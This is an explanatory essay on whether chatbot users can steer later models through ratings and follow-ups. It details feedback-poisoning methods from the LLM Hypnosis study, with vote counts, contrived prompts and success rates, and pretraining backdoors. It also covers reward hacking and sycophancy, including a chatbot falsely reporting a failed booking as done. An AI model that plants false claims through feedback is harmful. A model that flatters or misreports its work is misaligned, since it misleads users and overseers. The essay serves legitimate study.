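# Can users game a chatbot that is trained on their conversations?

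## How conversations become training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. After release, the companies behind these products store what people type, what the model answers and how people rate the answers, and they train later models on some of this data. People who use a chatbot today therefore have some influence over how later versions respond to other people. Most users don't think about this influence, but a few might use it deliberately.

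Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks a chatbot where to stay in her town, and the answer leaves out her hotel. She keeps asking for new answers until one puts her hotel at the top, then clicks the thumbs-up. She does this because she wants the next version of the model to give that answer to travellers more often, even though she doesn't think it is better than the earlier ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case, in which a single user with no special access prompts a model until its built-in randomness produces the wanted answer, then upvotes it. They report lasting changes in the answers the model gives to all users. Whether this would work amid the volume of ratings that a company like OpenAI collects is a separate question.

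### From one click to a new model

The hotel owner's click has to pass through several stages before it can change anything. First, the company has to store the conversation. This record, along with any ratings and the user's later actions, is called an interaction log, and it usually holds more than the one answer the user judged. OpenAI can use an entire conversation for training if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When people send feedback about Gemini with their chat history switched off, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

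Companies then select and clean the conversations. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content. Microsoft strips out names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and Google has people read a subset of chats. The companies publish little beyond this, but academic work shows how selection can be done. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) first discard every session in which the user left after the first answer. They then use a language model to sort the remaining follow-up messages and discard those that contain nothing useful.

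That sorting has a weakness, which Wang and colleagues call the signal-or-noise dilemma. When a user's correction is far from anything the model would have produced, it may contain information the model lacks or it may be rubbish, and the model has no good way to tell which. If α is the share of logs that are good, a log picked at random is noise with probability 1 − α. The paper finds that this probability is well below 1 − α for corrections close to what the model would have produced, but climbs back to roughly 1 − α for distant ones, so the check adds nothing there. This result depends on a plausible but unproven assumption about how good and bad feedback are distributed. If the assumption holds, the check may not help in cases like the hotel owner's, since a model has little basis for predicting facts about a little-known hotel.

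Training then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its answers, and the company tests and releases the result. The hotel owner sees no effect until the release. For the large chatbots, the wait is probably months, although the company behind the coding assistant Cursor has cut the whole cycle to about five hours. Conversations already used for training also tend to stay in the model. A Claude user who switches training off keeps new chats out of future training, but the old ones remain in training runs that have already started and in finished models, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

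After release, new users rate the new model's answers, and those ratings feed into the next round of training. If the hotel owner's vote worked, her hotel turns up in more answers and can collect more thumbs-ups, but more travellers can also mark it down.

### How a log changes the weights

The simplest way to train a model on conversations is to have it imitate them. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes fine-tuning, the stage after a model's general training, as giving it examples of appropriate outputs. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of an example given the words before it. A company can take such examples from conversations that went well. When a chat went badly, Google has its reviewers suggest better responses and uses those. A user who wants to get particular text into the training data this way controls the prompt, and with some patience can lead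 the model to say nearly anything. But she doesn't control its exact wording or whether the company picks her conversation from among those of hundreds of millions of people.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, meaning a judgement the user gives on purpose. Companies and researchers use these judgements to improve a model's answers through preference tuning. *ComPO* (2024) explains the simplest form of this method, in which users choose between two outputs and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more of what people generally prefer.

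- The developer trains a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score answers. The usual recipe assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point means that about 73% of people should choose A. The developer fits the scores to the recorded choices and then trains the chatbot to earn high ones.
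- The developer skips the scoring model and adjusts the chatbot straight from the pairs. *ComPO* and Wang and colleagues both do this, with a method called direct preference optimisation.

A vote can affect more than the prompt it came from, because the reward model also scores answers to questions that no rater saw. A vote for one hotel might raise the score of similar recommendations elsewhere, or it might have no noticeable effect. The user chooses how to vote and, by asking for new answers, has some influence over which ones are compared. She can't write the answer she votes for and has to wait for the model to produce it, which is why Hillel and colleagues depended on randomness. Changing a vote is also difficult. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users, notes that the interface gave them no way to modify feedback once sent, and that entering the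 same prompt again would probably produce a different answer.

Most people never click thumbs up or thumbs down, but their replies often show what they thought of the answer. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour, such as complaining in the next message, retrying, copying an answer, or keeping the code that the model wrote. Search engines have long learned from clicks in this way. Chat is harder to learn from, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a click picks out one result on a page, whereas people react to a chatbot's answer as a whole, if they react at all.

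Their own method turns complaints into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If a user complains that a news report about an academic paper is too technical and ignores the paper's effect on society, a language model turns the complaint into rules (use plain language, stress real-world impact) and rewrites the report to follow them. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The user wrote neither version, but her complaint determines what the training favors.

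Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rules and pairs. They run the model over its own earlier answer a second time, now with the user's next message included in the input, and compare how probable each word is in the two runs:

signal for a word = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

In their example, a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user objects that he asked for only YES or NO. Given the objection, the extra words become unlikely. If the probability of one of them falls from 0.9 to 0.1 (the figures are illustrative), its signal is about −2.2, and training makes that word less likely in answers to this kind of question. Training also raises the probability of words that become more likely given the objection.

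Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on real logs. They took around 20,000 conversations that people had held with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, dropped about 6,000 that had no follow-up, and trained four small open models on the other 14,000. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 46.1, though Qwen3-4B did slightly worse on hard maths and coding prompts. Users' ordinary complaints therefore contain usable information, and another developer who obtains the logs can use it to train its own model.

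According to their theory, under idealised assumptions, the method amounts to maximising whatever the person in the conversation wants. That is fine for the man who wanted YES or NO, but it also seems to favour a user who wants to manipulate the model. However, the proof assumes a stylised user and may not apply to someone who complains in order to influence the model. The signal proved robust to irrelevant follow-ups, but a targeted false complaint is a harder case. Of all the channels, this one gives the user the most scope for influence because she controls every word of the next message, though not how the model will interpret it.

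It is hard to know how much the large companies rely on any one of these routes. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" but gives no further detail. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that developers typically discard follow-up messages, which suggests that developers have so far trained mostly on ratings and chosen examples.

### Whose conversations go in

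By default, nearly all private users' conversations become training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats unless the user opts out. They also found that the policies often omit essential information. In March 2026, Kantrowitz's *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies that train on chats by default. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, also from 2026, adds Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

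Anthropic came to this late, and until 2025 it used consumer chats only if people had switched the setting on. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, and existing users did have to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second makes it clearer that people who click through the pop-up without reading it will have their chats used for training.

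The details below come from the companies' own pages where available, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and an xAI FAQ (2025) that is older than the rest.

| Chatbot | How a private user keeps chats out of training | Who is outside training by default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces; developers using the API | OpenAI |
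| Claude | Turn off the model-training setting under Privacy, or use an incognito chat | Claude for Work, Government and Education; API | Anthropic |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Work and school accounts may come under other terms | Google |
| Copilot | Opt out of training in the privacy settings | Organisational accounts, under-18s, people not signed in, and users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam | Microsoft |
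| Grok | Turn off "Improve the model", or use Private Chat | Business and enterprise customers | xAI |
| Meta AI | No way to opt out in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU | None listed | Engadget |

(The API is the connection through which other companies build a model into their own software.)

Feedback is an exception to the opt-out switches. At OpenAI, Google and xAI, it can go into training even after the user has opted out. Anthropic also treats a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as a separate permission. It then stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. A second page with the same title, for commercial products, makes the same exception for business customers, whose chats are otherwise kept out of training. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using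 it, which protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to notice that many thumbs-ups came from one person.

These controls protect people who don't want to contribute their conversations, but they don't stop anyone from contributing as much as possible by keeping the default setting and clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Because business accounts are exempt, private users, many of them on free plans, supply most of the conversations used to train a model that companies pay to use.

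### The shared model and personal memory

Many people who say they have "trained" their chatbot have only filled its memory. A memory feature keeps notes about one person, or looks up that person's old chats, and adds what it finds to the model's input in later conversations without changing its weights. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training, and Microsoft tells Copilot users they can opt out of training and still have a personalised chatbot.

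*ComPO* describes an ordinary chatbot as modelling p(y | x), the probability of answer y given input x, and a personalised one as modelling p(y | x, user). If the hotel owner tells the chatbot to remember that hers is the best hotel in town, it will immediately start recommending her hotel, but only to her. To reach anyone else, she has to change the shared model, a single set of weights that serves everyone, and there her feedback is mixed with everybody else's.

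The distinction between personalizing a chatbot and training it is less clear in research than in products. *ComPO* adapts answers to communities, using votes from members of Reddit forums. Kleine Buening and colleagues use follow-up messages from simulated users to adapt a model's weights to one person. If companies adopted that method, a user could train a model's weights without affecting anyone else.

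### What counts as gaming

A user games the model by writing messages or rating answers to change what the model later learns, and not only to get or judge the current answer. Logs don't record users' purposes, which makes gaming harder to identify.

Users game a chatbot when the effect they hope to have on later models changes what they type or click. An honest complaint doesn't count. The man who wanted YES or NO was trying to get a proper answer, and if a later model learns from his irritation, that is a side effect. Someone who marks a bad answer down in the hope that the company will fix it isn't gaming either, since that is what the button is for. Respondents to the survey in *Constraining Participation* mostly had ChatGPT's performance in mind when they sent feedback, so honest judgement is probably the normal case, although people who game a system are unlikely to say so in a survey.

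Tricks that work only inside one conversation don't count either. A user who gets a chatbot to break its rules with a clever story changes the answers in that chat, while the model stays the same for everyone else. The log might later be used for training, but that wasn't the user's goal.

A model can also, in a sense, game its users. If its training rewards thumbs-ups, it may learn to flatter people and agree with them even when doing so makes its answers less true or useful, a habit known as sycophancy. Honest ratings are enough to cause this. Because sycophancy and manipulation by users both arise through user feedback, it is easy to mistake one for the other in the data.

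Gaming itself takes several forms, and they overlap:

- **Shaping one's own results.** A programmer who dislikes comments in code marks down every answer that contains them, including good ones, so that he gets fewer in future. This makes most sense where the system adapts to him alone.
- **Strategic misreporting.** A user gives feedback that differs from her real opinion in order to move the trained model towards what she wants. Someone who mildly prefers short answers might rate every long one as terrible, to make her vote count for more. The hotel owner belongs here.
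- **Feedback poisoning.** A user plants a false claim or a harmful habit through the feedback channel that is open to everyone. Hillel and colleagues planted invented facts, insecure programming practices and false financial news. If the hotel had closed years ago, its owner would belong here too.
- **Collective action.** Many users change their behaviour together so that the system learns something they have agreed on. The hotel owners of a whole region could do it, and so could a political movement or the fans of a band.

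*Constraining Participation* observes that ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect reactions from one person at a time and give users no place to discuss them, which in effect discourages collective feedback. A group that wanted to act together would have to organise elsewhere, such as on a forum or in a group chat, and the company would receive only separate individual ratings.

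## Four answers to the question

Researchers disagree about how much users such as the hotel owner matter. Some think companies have left their training open to abuse. Others think the risk is small, because one person's ratings have little effect among millions. Some worry more about the model learning to game its users, and others argue that people are entitled to steer a system that a company builds from their data. Several of these views are compatible, and some researchers hold more than one.

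### Feedback is open to abuse

The argument for this begins with the fact that users choose both the prompt and the rating, so companies train on signals from what Hillel and colleagues call "fully user-controlled contexts". The formula for preference tuning treats a rating the same way whether or not the user meant it.

The user can also supply the answer she wants instead of waiting for the model to produce it by chance. She can put a sentence in her prompt, ask the model to repeat at random either that sentence or a different one, and reward it when it repeats the one she wants. Training then reinforces that sentence, even though the model only produced it because she asked.

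The argument also works only if what the model learns in this odd conversation carries over to ordinary ones. If it does, anyone with an account can change what the model tells other people without breaking into any system. Hillel and colleagues admit that this carryover seems implausible at first, since people often assume that habits learned in contrived situations don't spread to other situations. The argument depends on this step more than any other, and checking it takes an experiment.

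*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a national security perspective. The report is about attackers who secretly alter AI systems, and it mostly assumes that poisoning the later stages of training takes an insider, because that data is largely private. A footnote makes an exception for models that keep learning from users. Attackers could repeatedly draw out answers that promote a hostile ideology, give them a thumbs-up and gradually shift the model toward it. Banerjee and Aarne also think that companies probably check this later training data less carefully than the internet text they use earlier. Still, they seem not to rank feedback among the main dangers, because they discuss it only in a footnote.

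### The risk is small

It is harder to find people who defend the opposite view in their own words. Hillel and colleagues describe it as widespread, but they do so in order to argue against it. They give three reasons for it:

- A company combines ratings from so many people that one biased or malicious user hardly counts. This is dilution.
- Preference tuning seems to change a model's tone, style and safety behaviour while leaving its factual knowledge mostly alone.
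- Users can't write the answers they rate or add training examples directly.

These reasons are stronger together, because a user has to overcome all three. Even if her ratings are not too diluted to matter, she still has to get the model to say what she wants, and the training still has to change more than the model's style. Someone who accepts all this can treat gaming as an ordinary data-quality problem, which companies handle by cleaning the logs and testing the new model.

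Hillel and colleagues cite only an OpenAI post from April 2025 for the general claim that feedback is low-risk. That post was about a ChatGPT update that had become too eager to please, so it is an odd source for the claim. It is therefore unclear how many developers hold this view.

Two papers support the dilution answer. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study how groups can influence a learning system in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, and they accept that a single person lacks leverage where data is plentiful. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) make a related point in *Data Leverage* about people who withhold their data. Models gain less from each additional example, so a company with billions of users may not notice when a small group leaves.

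But the hotel owner's chances probably depend less on how many people use the chatbot than on how many rate answers about hotels in her town, and almost nobody may do that. Real training is more complicated, but if a developer simply counted votes, changing one vote in 1,000 would move the share of thumbs-ups by a tenth of a percentage point, while changing one in ten would move it by ten points.

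The claim about style is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a coding assistant can develop a dangerous habit, such as leaving out a security check, without losing any factual knowledge. The third reason is weaker wherever companies train on follow-up messages, because users write those themselves.

### The model may learn to game its users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are concerned with what happens when the model, and not the user, finds the weakness in the system. Their argument goes roughly like this:

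1. Training that maximises a score rewards anything that raises the score, including influencing the people who give it.
2. People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. They like to hear that they are right, they give their rating before the consequences arrive, and they can't see everything the chatbot does.
3. Companies have good commercial reasons to train on users' approval. It costs them nothing, it tracks how satisfied customers are, and it helps them adapt the chatbot to each person.
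4. So this kind of training will tend to produce models that flatter, mislead or manipulate people, even if nobody intends it.

In one example from Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tries to book a flight and gets an error that the user can't see. Admitting the failure will probably get the chatbot a thumbs-down, while claiming that the booking went through gets a thumbs-up, because the user won't find out until later. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. Williams and colleagues blame the imperfect feedback rather than any particular training method, and they expect more powerful methods to make the manipulation more effective.

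There is a more general version of this idea in the theory of prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, consider platforms whose predictions influence the people they are about, as when a video site recommends a video and so makes people more likely to watch it. Let φ be the current model and θ its replacement. D(φ) is the data that people produce while φ is in use, D(θ) is the data they will produce once θ replaces it, and Risk is the model's average error on that data. Then:

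Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation is true by definition, but it separates two ways a platform can do well. It can make the term before the brackets small by fitting people as they are now, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can also make the bracketed term negative by changing how people behave, which they call steering. For a chatbot, learning would mean giving better answers, and steering would mean making users easier to please. This is only an analogy, since their theory covers predictions, not approval ratings, but it shows why a developer who looks only at total satisfaction can't tell the two apart.

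*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) deals with chatbots directly. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a kind of preference tuning that usually uses a reward model. The paper works out conditions under which people's preferences lead to a bias in the reward model and then to a change in the chatbot's behaviour. The authors worry that uncritical agreement can reinforce unsafe beliefs and bad decisions.

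Some people who have worked in the industry share this worry. After OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to ChatGPT's training in 2025, Ryan Lowe, a former employee, said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, said that a model trained on user ratings has to influence people in order to cheat, whereas cheating on maths problems produces faulty answers.

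### Some steering is legitimate

Vincent and colleagues approach the subject from the side of the users. Their argument is that technology companies depend on data that the public produces by clicking, rating and posting, while the public gets little of the money and has little say in how companies use the data. People can therefore use this dependence to demand changes, much as workers can use an employer's dependence on their labour. Vincent and colleagues call this power data leverage, and they describe three ways to use it:

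| Method | What people do | What it could mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Withhold or delete data | Switching training off |
| Data poisoning | Contribute harmful data | Upvoting bad answers |
| Conscious data contribution | Give data to a competitor | Moving to a rival and rating its answers |

Only poisoning clearly counts as gaming the model, though a campaign of helpful ratings for a rival comes close. In *A short guide to data strikes*, Nick Vincent applies the idea to AI companies. He argues that acting on it has become much easier, so people might as well prepare to "vote with" their data, but he doesn't endorse a campaign for or against any particular company.

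Other researchers study groups that change a system directly, without bargaining with the company. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, present coordinated action by users as a complement to regulation and to the companies' own design choices. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) concerns people who are harmed by a system and don't expect the platform to fix it. Its method changes the inputs to a finished model, so it isn't gaming in the sense used here, but its moral argument that people may act from outside the platform when it offers them no remedy also applies to gaming. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that most research on attacks assumes bad intentions, although some researchers have used the same techniques to make systems fairer.

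Vincent and colleagues think that whether people see an act of poisoning as political dissent or as sabotage depends on the society and the details of the case. Withholding data raises the fewest problems. Poisoning is deceptive by nature, may break laws against computer abuse, and could hurt people who rely on a system for accessibility or medical decisions. They think that vandalising Wikipedia to target the companies that use it would very likely do more harm than good.

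By these standards the hotel owner has a weak case, since her rating is false and harms travellers. A group of wheelchair users who agree to mark down every recommendation of a hotel they can't enter has a much better case. They are still trying to change the model's recommendations to everyone else, but their ratings are honest, and they have only agreed to give more of them.

Some writers go further. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) places poisoning in a tradition that includes the Alabama bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The boycott comparison is weak in one respect, because the boycotters acted openly, whereas poisoning works best when the company doesn't notice. The salt is a closer match, partly because it affected the hotel's guests, as poisoning affects a chatbot's users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to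 corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information, and warns of collateral damage.

Vincent and colleagues also point out that hate groups can use the same methods. The people best placed to use sophisticated poisoning are machine learning researchers and other technical experts, rather than the least powerful members of the public.

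### Which answers can be true together

Dilution and data leverage can both be true, because one user may be powerless while a large group is not. Dilution is also compatible with the worry about manipulation. It reduces the influence of a user whose ratings differ from everyone else's, but it doesn't weaken a preference that most users share. If millions of people sincerely prefer flattery, collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely.

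Williams and colleagues accept that users can game the model too. They list deliberate steering towards harmful behaviour as one reason feedback can be bad. A company that trains on approval may therefore face both problems at once, and a few malicious users could make a model's existing bad tendencies worse.

People who fear abuse and people who defend data leverage largely agree about what users can do, but disagree about whether it is always wrong. Defences against poisoning are a problem for anyone who supports it as a form of protest, because a company that can find and delete the hotel owner's ratings can probably do the same to protesters' ratings. Vincent and colleagues point out that poisoning then amounts to a data strike, since its only effect is that the company loses some data.

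The answers conflict mainly over the claim that feedback is low-risk, which can't be right if a single ordinary user can reliably change the shared model, or if honest ratings are enough to teach a model to manipulate people.

### Where they disagree

Five questions separate these positions, and evidence can help with each of them.

- Can a few users change a shared model? Hillel and colleagues think that the number of false ratings matters more than their share of the total, in which case collecting more honest ratings gives little protection. Dilution requires the share to matter. Hardt and colleagues conclude that groups making up a very small fraction of users can have significant control over a platform's algorithm, but a small fraction of a large platform is still a lot of people. A tenth of a percent of 100 million users is 100,000.
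- Do they gain by it? Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would bother, because ransomware and data theft pay better. They consider a scheme in which an attacker biases models in favour of certain shares and buys them beforehand, and conclude that the effect on trading would be too hard to predict. But they have difficult attacks in mind, and a thumbs-up takes a second. For groups, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, note that members may run risks by altering their data, so they need to estimate the effect before they act.
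- Do people do it when they can? A weakness can exist for years without anyone using it. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of respondents were already stopping or changing their use of technology in protest, but quitting a product is much simpler than organising false ratings. A researcher interviewed in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) doubted that people who use a search engine for five seconds would see themselves as a community.
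- Which loop appears in practice, users gaming the model or the model gaming its users? A good rating on a bad answer fits both. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which someone praises a chatbot for answers that break its rules. He may have wanted to influence later models, but it seems at least as likely that he was just pleased.
- Can developers remove gaming without losing honest feedback? A filter for harmful content might catch that conversation, but it would miss the hotel owner, whose preferred answer looks harmless. A filter for unusual rating patterns might catch her and the wheelchair users as well. Testing the finished model helps most with broad changes. Banerjee and Aarne think political bias is fairly easy to detect by asking a model many political questions, but no company is likely to test what its model says about one small hotel.

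## Whether a few users can change a model for everyone

In the laboratory, one person can change a small model's answers for everyone just by prompting it and voting on its responses. The evidence comes mainly from a study by Hillel and colleagues, first posted in July 2025 and since revised. They found large effects when the trained model chose between two given answers, but mostly much smaller ones when it answered in its own words.

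### What the attacker could do

Like the hotel owner, the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Acting as the company, the researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones, trained the model on the mixture and tested what it had learned.

The first version of the study used Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely available model with 7 billion weights, and the revised version added a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Both are almost certainly much smaller than the models behind the big chatbots. The basic training set had 2,000 rated answers. To represent honest users, 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection. The other 200 came from the attacker, and one patient person could probably rate that many answers in a day or two.

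The attacker tried to plant three kinds of content:

- facts about an invented animal called a wag, which supposedly lives in the African jungle
- false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index or an emergency rise in American interest rates
- a bad programming habit, in which the model writes code that connects to a financial website without checking that the site is genuine, so that a third party could intercept the data

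### Why a vote in an odd conversation carries over

A model that wasn't trained on any text about wags won't describe one by chance, so the attacker supplies two sentences and sets up a conversation in which the model picks one at random.

The study mostly trains with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a kind of preference tuning that learns from single thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs and doesn't need pairs of answers. For each rated answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

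loss = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, r is log(new probability of the answer / original probability), and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. β controls the balance between following the votes and staying close to the original model. A thumbs-up raises r, which makes the answer more likely.

A simplified case shows why an attacker has the most influence when the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Suppose the model gives the planted answer with probability p. The push from a thumbs-up is proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. But the attacker can only reward the planted answer when it appears, which happens with probability p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when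 p is 1% or 99%.

This first step can work on a commercial model. On a conference poster about the work, Hillel and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time in the contrived conversation, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr. They didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so they didn't test whether it would then have given the planted answer to other users.

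The habit can spread from the contrived conversation into ordinary ones because the model uses the same weights for both. A change that makes a sentence about wags more likely in one conversation tends to make it more likely in similar conversations too. Hillel and colleagues therefore also tried including the ordinary question in the contrived prompt, to make the two conversations more similar.

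### Choosing between two answers

In the main test, the trained model was given questions with two possible answers, one planted and one harmless. The table shows the share of questions for which the model assigned a higher probability to the planted answer.

| Planted content | Where the rewarded answers came from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | The attacker wrote them | 5% | 97% |
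| Invented animal | The model, in a contrived conversation | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal | The same, with the ordinary question included | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | The model, in a contrived conversation with the ordinary question included | 34% | 86.7% |
| Insecure code | The model, in a contrived conversation | 0–3% | 53% |

No ordinary user could achieve the first result, because it requires direct access to the training data. Hillel and colleagues included it to find out how much preference tuning can teach at all. Compared with this result, an attacker who has to work through the model's own answers loses between a third and a half of the effect. The remaining effect is still large, which is evidence against the view that preference tuning changes only a model's style.

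The news result, whose final figure comes from the poster, is based on the most training runs. For each mixture of poisoned and ordinary feedback, Hillel and colleagues trained 60 models on each of four headlines. The starting figure of 34% is high for false claims, which they attribute to the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter model. For the code result, the attacker had to supply a larger share of the training data, 40% of the 5,000 examples.

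A developer who tested only the model's general ability would probably have missed the change. Even in the 97% case, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### Answering in its own words

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared sentences. For the revised study, Hillel and colleagues also asked open questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether the answers repeated the planted claims or leaned towards them. At ordinary volumes of poisoned feedback, the invented facts didn't appear. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 training examples, the invented facts appeared in 16% of answers. The poster gives similarly low figures for large volumes of training data, 11% for the animal and 8% for the false news.

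This is compatible with the high multiple-choice scores, because a sentence can become more likely than one alternative and still be very unlikely. Suppose the planted sentence starts with a probability of one in a billion and the harmless one with one in a million. If training makes the planted sentence 10,000 times as likely, it reaches one in 100,000 and beats the harmless one in every multiple-choice question. A user who asked an open question would still almost never see it.

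The two sets of results also come from models trained in different ways. For the open questions, Hillel and colleagues used smaller training steps and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. So some of the gap may come from the training rather than the questions.

Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open answers. This is probably because it takes only one changed setting in code the model can already write, whereas the animal is a new fact. The hotel owner could be in either position. If the model already has information about her hotel, her votes only have to move it up a list. Otherwise, she has to teach it a new fact, which the study suggests is much harder.

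The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. In the revised abstract, they conclude that the effects persist under both methods, and elsewhere they call the results comparable. But for DPO they report a rise of 11% relative to the model before any fine-tuning, which could mean 11 percentage points or something smaller. Either is far below the gains of 46 and 60 points under KTO.

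Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested little. The first version covers two invented things, four headlines and one programming flaw. They had no access to a commercial training process, and they note that companies may already filter out this kind of feedback. They contacted the major providers about the problem. No independent team appears to have repeated the study, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage.

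### When other people's feedback helps

Hillel and colleagues used the financial headlines to test the dilution argument, which holds that honest ratings should outweigh a few dishonest ones. They varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback separately. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the attacker's success rate from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same addition raised it from 32% to 73%, so five times as much ordinary feedback lowered the attacker's final success rate by only 12 percentage points.

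Those figures come from the first version. The revised version reports 73% with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The attacker would have supplied about 9% of the training data in the first version and 1% in the revised one, though a single user could cast enough votes for either.

Dilution can fail because most feedback is about something else. For small changes to the weights, the effect of training on a planted answer is roughly a sum over all the ratings:

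change in log P(planted answer | ordinary question) ≈ η · Σ fᵢ · sᵢ

Here η is the size of the training steps, fᵢ is the vote (+1 or −1), and sᵢ is the overlap between the rated answer and the planted one, meaning how much making the rated answer more likely also makes the planted one more likely. If the attacker casts 200 thumbs-ups, each with an overlap of 0.5, those votes add 100 to the sum. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and cover letters, with an overlap close to zero, add almost nothing, so they barely affect the planted answer. A hundred thumbs-downs on the planted answer itself, each with an overlap of 1, would cancel the attack.

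Other users' feedback therefore cancels a planted claim only if it concerns the same question. An attacker who wants a chatbot to name the wrong winner of a famous election competes with everyone who has rated an answer about that election. Thumbs-ups for the true answer also count against him, because making that answer more likely makes the false one less likely. The hotel owner has less competition because few other people rate answers about his hotel, except perhaps the owner of a rival hotel.

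Timing also helps the attacker. Ordinary users can't give a false claim a thumbs-down until they see the model make it, so their ratings arrive only after the company has released the poisoned version. The company can then use those ratings to correct the next version.

Hillel and colleagues tested only the kind of dilution that, by this reasoning, should fail. Their ordinary examples had nothing to do with the planted claims, and Zephyr had already been trained on the same data. They didn't test how well an attack works when other users give honest ratings on the same subject. They add on their poster that ordinary feedback helps planted behaviour spread to new situations, but the fall from 85% to 73% suggests that overall it slightly reduced the attack's effect on the headlines.

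A company can also reduce the number of poisoned examples that reach training by using only a random sample of its data. Training on every rating would include all 200 of the attacker's votes, however many other people rate answers, while a random 1% sample would probably include only about two. This helps because the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data, and the attacker doesn't control how many are sampled.

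### The evidence from planted documents

Research on an earlier stage of training gives stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. They tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model, since larger models train on more clean ones.

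Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, while 100 were too few. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so success appears to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

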